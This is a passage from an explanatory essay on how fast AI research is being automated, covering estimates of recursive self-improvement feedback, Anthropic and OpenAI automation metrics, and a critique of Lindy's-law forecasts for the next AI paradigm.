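Measured research productivity can fall even if each researcher discovers as much as before. In the table above, every researcher adds the same amount of knowledge each year, but research productivity falls sixteenfold in four years by Bloom and colleagues' measure, because it uses percentage growth. If productivity in the economy grows by constant amounts, as Philippon argues, some of the measured decline comes from expressing growth in percentages.

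### How fast research effort in AI has grown

Research effort in AI has grown far faster than in chipmaking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, cites estimates that total staff at the leading developers, including people who are not researchers, grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Developers use most of their research computing for experiments rather than the final training of products, and at OpenAI in 2024 the share used for experiments was about 90%.

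Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research effort roughly tripled each year. They combine this with one of the lower estimates of algorithmic progress, also threefold a year, so each doubling of efficiency required a doubling of effort, the same one-to-one ratio as in the invented example. If efficiency has really grown tenfold a year, each doubling has taken about 40% more effort than the last. In chipmaking, where effort rose 18-fold over some twenty doublings of density, each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the last. The comparison is loose, partly because the AI figure includes computing power as well as people.

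On either estimate, the leading developers could not keep up this growth for long by hiring. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would employ more than 30 million people after eight years. If effort slowed to 30% growth a year, then at the one-to-one ratio efficiency would eventually grow by only 30% a year too. AI systems could remove this limit, because a developer with enough chips can run as many copies of a model as it likes.

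### How much research AI already does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did not reach AL5 in any area. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings.

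The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work would add to that speedup, but the index does not show by how much.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks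 of four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once.

OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest of the work.

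Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher but less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, noting that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

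*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI has automated. It proposes tracking measures such as capital's share of research spending, which should rise as computers take over work from people.

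### Whether the loop sustains itself

If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, progress could in principle keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who call this self-sustaining acceleration, estimate that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage, and that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI. An extra ECI point therefore leads to another point only if it raises research effort by about 15%. If it raises effort by less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration dies out.

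They roughly estimate that the actual increase is 9% per point. They assume that AI tools had little effect on engineers' productivity in February 2025, and that Anthropic's fourfold figure is the effect of a model 16 points better. An increase of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points.

Feedback below the threshold could still more than double the eventual effect of an improvement. At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.56 of a further point, which leads to about 0.32 of another, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.3 points. Because the loop cannot sustain itself, the pace of progress would rise to a new level and then stop rising.

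The estimate of 9% per ECI point is probably too high, because it relies on the staff poll and because coding is only part of research. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2% to 4% per point. But the 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain had come with the last four ECI points, each of those points would have added about 19%.

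The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold, because each unit of effort would produce less. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but plausible changes to their inputs could reverse it.

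Their calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that more capable models earn, which buys more chips. This strengthens the feedback, but building data centres takes longer than changing code.

Evidence about the pace of progress is mixed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace. METR later found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic and attributed 80% of the increase to AI. That share amounts to a factor of about 1.7, which is compatible with the system card. Naam reports nearly flat 80% time horizons for OpenAI, which suggests that researchers still have to check most of what agents produce, limiting how much time the agents save.

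### Improving a paradigm and finding the next one

The best evidence of AI speeding up research comes from work within the existing paradigm. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code for training a small AI system as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task suits AI well because the goal is fixed and a computer can check every attempt.

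Gains of this kind can run out quickly. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total cost by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient would cut it by only half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid on whatever AI can improve until the remaining parts limit further gains.

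Automation could also use up a paradigm faster without bringing the next one closer. Suppose today's methods have eight years of improvement left at the old pace, and the next breakthrough is eight years away. If AI quadruples the pace of improvement but doesn't speed up the search for new paradigms, the improvements run out after two years and the next breakthrough is still six years away. The current S-curve becomes steeper, but the gap between breakthroughs stays the same. A speed-up like the one METR measured at Anthropic could be the steep part of such a curve.

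Anthropic accepts that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, but argues that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. That may be enough for fast progress while the current paradigm lasts. The argument is weaker over longer periods, because one design change, the transformer, accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

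Evidence that AI can find new paradigms is thin. The closest case is an Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Someone looking for a new paradigm has no such rules and has to decide which problem is worth years of work.

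Anthropic also tested research judgement directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, the result shows improvement between models but doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The decisions were also small ones within existing projects. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal part of what coding agents wrote in August 2026, and people set the research priorities.

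Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in the taste and execution of AI systems doing research. A good rating for an idea is much weaker evidence than a working method, and none of these results is an AI-originated method on the scale of the transformer.

Even an AI that could do all of today's AI research might not quickly become capable of everything else. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most skills require practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. It also argues that simulations cannot fill the gap, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand. If so, the next paradigm may depend on experience in the wider world, which faster research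 inside a company would not provide. But Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that a system built only to improve benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn efficiently from a few examples while in use. That discovery is still hypothetical, but it would be a breakthrough by most definitions and would turn narrow progress into much broader progress.

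## Forecasting the next paradigm from the age of the last

Many AI researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In two May 2026 essays on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that this doubt is not enough to conclude, as some people do, that AGI must be far off. He uses little more than the dates of past events to estimate how long the current trend will last and how soon a new paradigm might arrive.

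### Who thinks a new paradigm is needed

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that recognise images, takes the most definite position. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to start his own company, AMI, which builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, reports his argument in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that does a job without training. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are easier to predict. His examples are good evidence that current AI handles the physical world badly, but weaker evidence about work that people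 do entirely on a computer, where most of the measured gains have come.

According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that models still could not keep learning from experience. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the same year that AGI might require one or two more major breakthroughs in addition to scaling.

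In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The first reasoning models were then only six months old, so opinion may have shifted since. Even if the respondents are right, AGI could still be near, because a new approach might come soon.

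### Where Alexander's figures come from

Alexander relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He first applies it to the scaling trend, which most people date from 2019. The trend was seven years old in 2026, so it might be expected to last another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

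He then applies the rule to breakthroughs. The transformer was nine years old, so he gives an equally large advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Deep learning was 16 years old by his dating, so he gives an advance of that size a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. He points out that people who expect language models to be enough for AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

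The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the formula behind these figures. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its life and find that it is t years old. It will last at least s more years only if no more than t/(t + s) of its life has passed. If every point in its life is equally likely to be the present, then

chance of lasting at least s more years = t / (t + s)

and the chance of ending sooner is s/(t + s). For a seven-year trend and two further years, that is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 25% when s is a third of t, which gives 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. It reaches 50% when s equals t, so the median remaining life is the present age.

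The average remaining life, however, is infinite, because the formula makes very long lifespans unlikely but not unlikely enough to keep the average finite. If we count only the next hundred years, a seven-year-old trend has an average of 19 years left. The average rises to 35 years if we count the next thousand, and to 83 if we count the next million. The seven years that Astral Codex Ten gives as the AI trend's remaining life "on average" should therefore be called the median, the word the same essay uses in its geyser example.

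Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that no single distribution can make both the average and the median remaining lifetime equal to the present age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law, meant the average. His version squares the formula, so the chance of lasting s more years is (t/(t + s))². The seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years instead of 22%. The times by which a new paradigm has a 25% chance of arriving fall from 3 and 5.3 years to 1.4 and 2.5.

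### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that we observe at a random moment and know nothing else of use. The physicist Carlton Caves objects that observing at a random moment does not justify the forecast if we do know something else of use. Once you learn that a particular dog is twelve, your forecast should depend on what you know about dogs, even though half of all dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives. In 1999 Caves found six dogs older than ten and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, partly because his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that Caves would have won every bet.

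Gott's own tests support his rule less than they seem to. Ord reports that Gott made predictions for 44 New York plays running on one day in 1993, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% range. But that range put a play's remaining run anywhere from 1/39 of its age to 39 times its age. Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that anyone could succeed with a range that wide, and that the real test is the high probability the rule gives to very long lifespans.

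The rule does badly on AI by that test. It gives the seven-year trend a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years. If the computing power used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year for that long, it would rise by a factor of about 10^44. We can rule this out on physical and economic grounds, so we know too much for the rule to apply. Caves accepts the rule only for something with no identifiable time scale, and AI has several, such as how long it takes to build data centres and how fast companies can raise money. Alexander offers the rule as a default for people who distrust detailed models of this kind, but someone could distrust those models and still accept that physics and economics limit growth.

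People also don't ask about AI at random moments. Few argue about the end of a trend until it has become impressive, whereas someone may walk past a geyser at any point in its cycle. If the question seldom comes up early in a trend, the present is more likely to fall late in the trend's life, and the remaining time will tend to be shorter than the rule implies.

The start date is also a choice, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that a closely related rule counts only the years after that date. Dating the AI trend from AlexNet in 2012 lowers the chance that it ends within two years from 22% to about 13%. Alexander also describes the relevant age as the time since the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI found such a change with the first reasoning models in late 2024, about twenty months before his essay. Counting from then would raise the chance of another change within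 two years to 55%. The rule doesn't predict the direction of that change, so it could be a further speed-up.

### Three forecasts from the same dates

If breakthroughs are independent and arrive at a known, constant average rate, the expected wait for the next one does not depend on how long ago the last one came, just as a fair coin is no more likely to land heads after a run of tails. If the rate is rising, the expected wait gets shorter every year.

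The table applies all three models to the first four landmarks on Alexander's list: the neural network (1955), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017). It includes only advances assumed to be at least as large as the transformer, so it omits human feedback and reasoning. The constant rate is three arrivals in the 71 years after the first, or one every 24 years. The rising rate doubles every 20 years and is set so that it would also have produced three arrivals on average over the same period. Under the rising rate, the chance that the next landmark arrives within the next s years is 1 − exp(−3.28 × (2^(s/20) − 1)).

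| Next advance as large as the transformer | Lindy's law | Constant rate | Rate doubling every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 25% | 12% | 30% |
| Within 5 years | 36% | 19% | 46% |
| Within 9 years | 50% | 32% | 70% |
| Within 16 years | 64% | 49% | 91% |
| Median wait from 2026 | 9 years | 16 years | 5.5 years |
| Median wait from 2031, if none has come | 14 years | 16 years | 4.7 years |

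The last row holds the two rates fixed and shows how five more years without a breakthrough would change each model's forecast. The predicted wait for the next breakthrough gets longer under Lindy's law, stays the same under a constant rate, and gets shorter under a rising rate.

We can't determine from the dates which model is right. On the Laplace test, these four landmarks are compatible with a constant rate (U = 0.63). The choice depends mainly on how one interprets the 43 years between 1967 and 2010. Lindy's law ignores that gap because it uses only the most recent date. The constant-rate model counts it in full, and the rising-rate model attributes it to the lower rate at the time.

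Lindy's law can also result from a constant rate that nobody knows. Ord supposes that the rate k could be anything from 0 to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. The chance of waiting t years without an event is e^(−kt) for a given k, and averaging over all the possible values gives

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

Once t is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), so the chance of waiting at least s more years is again t/(t + s). The underlying rate never changes, but a longer wait is stronger evidence that it is low. This version does not assume that we are observing at a random moment, and it supports Alexander's argument better than the geyser example does.

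But it leaves out the earlier gaps, which are also evidence about the rate if the rate is constant. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses the whole record. If n events followed the first one over T years, the chance of no event in the next s years is (T/(T + s))^n. In its example of large earthquakes in Chile, the latest date alone gave a 52% chance of another within seven and a half years, and the latest three dates gave 62%. For the AI landmarks, T is 71 and n is 3, and the extra dates lower the chance of an advance within three years from 25% to 12%, or to 15% with the imaginary extra event that Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding. Without that event, the median wait is 18 years.

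Alexander believes that growing numbers of researchers keep the time between advances roughly constant. This is in effect the constant-rate model, which gives a longer wait than Lindy's law when applied to his own dates. Yet he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. The bound holds only if recent decades are a better guide than the whole record. Giving them more weight is reasonable, since computers before 1990 were far too slow for modern deep learning, but it assumes that the rate of breakthroughs has risen. Ord shows that Lindy's law breaks down when the rate rises exponentially, even if nobody knows its level. Forecasts that assume this kind of acceleration should therefore use a rising rate from the start.

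The rule would have performed poorly in the past. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of an equally large advance by 2026, and by Alexander's count none came. One miss proves little, but the long gap before deep learning shows a more general weakness. The rule's median forecast for the next landmark would have been 1969 if made in 1968, and 2051 if made in 2009, a year before deep learning arrived. Ord proves that estimates made this way at regular intervals will always be too low half the time and too high the other half, whatever the true pattern of lifespans. The errors can therefore balance perfectly even when most of the forecasts are decades out.

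### Where a new paradigm would start

Even if a new paradigm arrived soon, it could need years to catch up with the old one. In Foster's account, a new technology usually performs worse at first than the one it will replace, and ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander expects no such delay. He thinks companies spent most of those five years scaling up, and that they now have enough computing power to train a new kind of model at full size as soon as they are willing to take the risk. He thinks a new paradigm would most likely start at the level of performance where language models stop, and improve at the same rate.

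Gundlach and colleagues' experiments partly support him. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with computing power, so a new method that scaled in the same way would show a large advantage immediately if its first serious trial used today's computing power. Reasoning models are a recent precedent, since they started above the trend of earlier models. But they were language models with further training, and could use everything developers had already built.

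LeCun's world models would have a harder start. They need experience of the physical world, which text cannot fully supply and more chips do not provide. Developers would also have to find out which version of a new method works before paying for a full-sized run, and small trials may not show which one does. Existing computing power shortens the last stage of development much more than these earlier stages.

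Alexander also expects companies to avoid the risk of new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. He thinks that if progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had. This fits poorly with his use of Lindy's law, because if companies have had little reason to look for a replacement, the nine years since the transformer partly reflect a lack of demand and are a poor guide to how long a determined search would take. Such a search might take less time, as he suggests, or the untested proposals might all fail.

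His expectation that progress would continue at the same rate has the least support. Sharp changes of speed were common in Grace's collection of technological trends, and AI progress had one when reasoning models arrived. Progress under a successor to language models could be faster or slower, and we couldn't infer which from the date it arrived.
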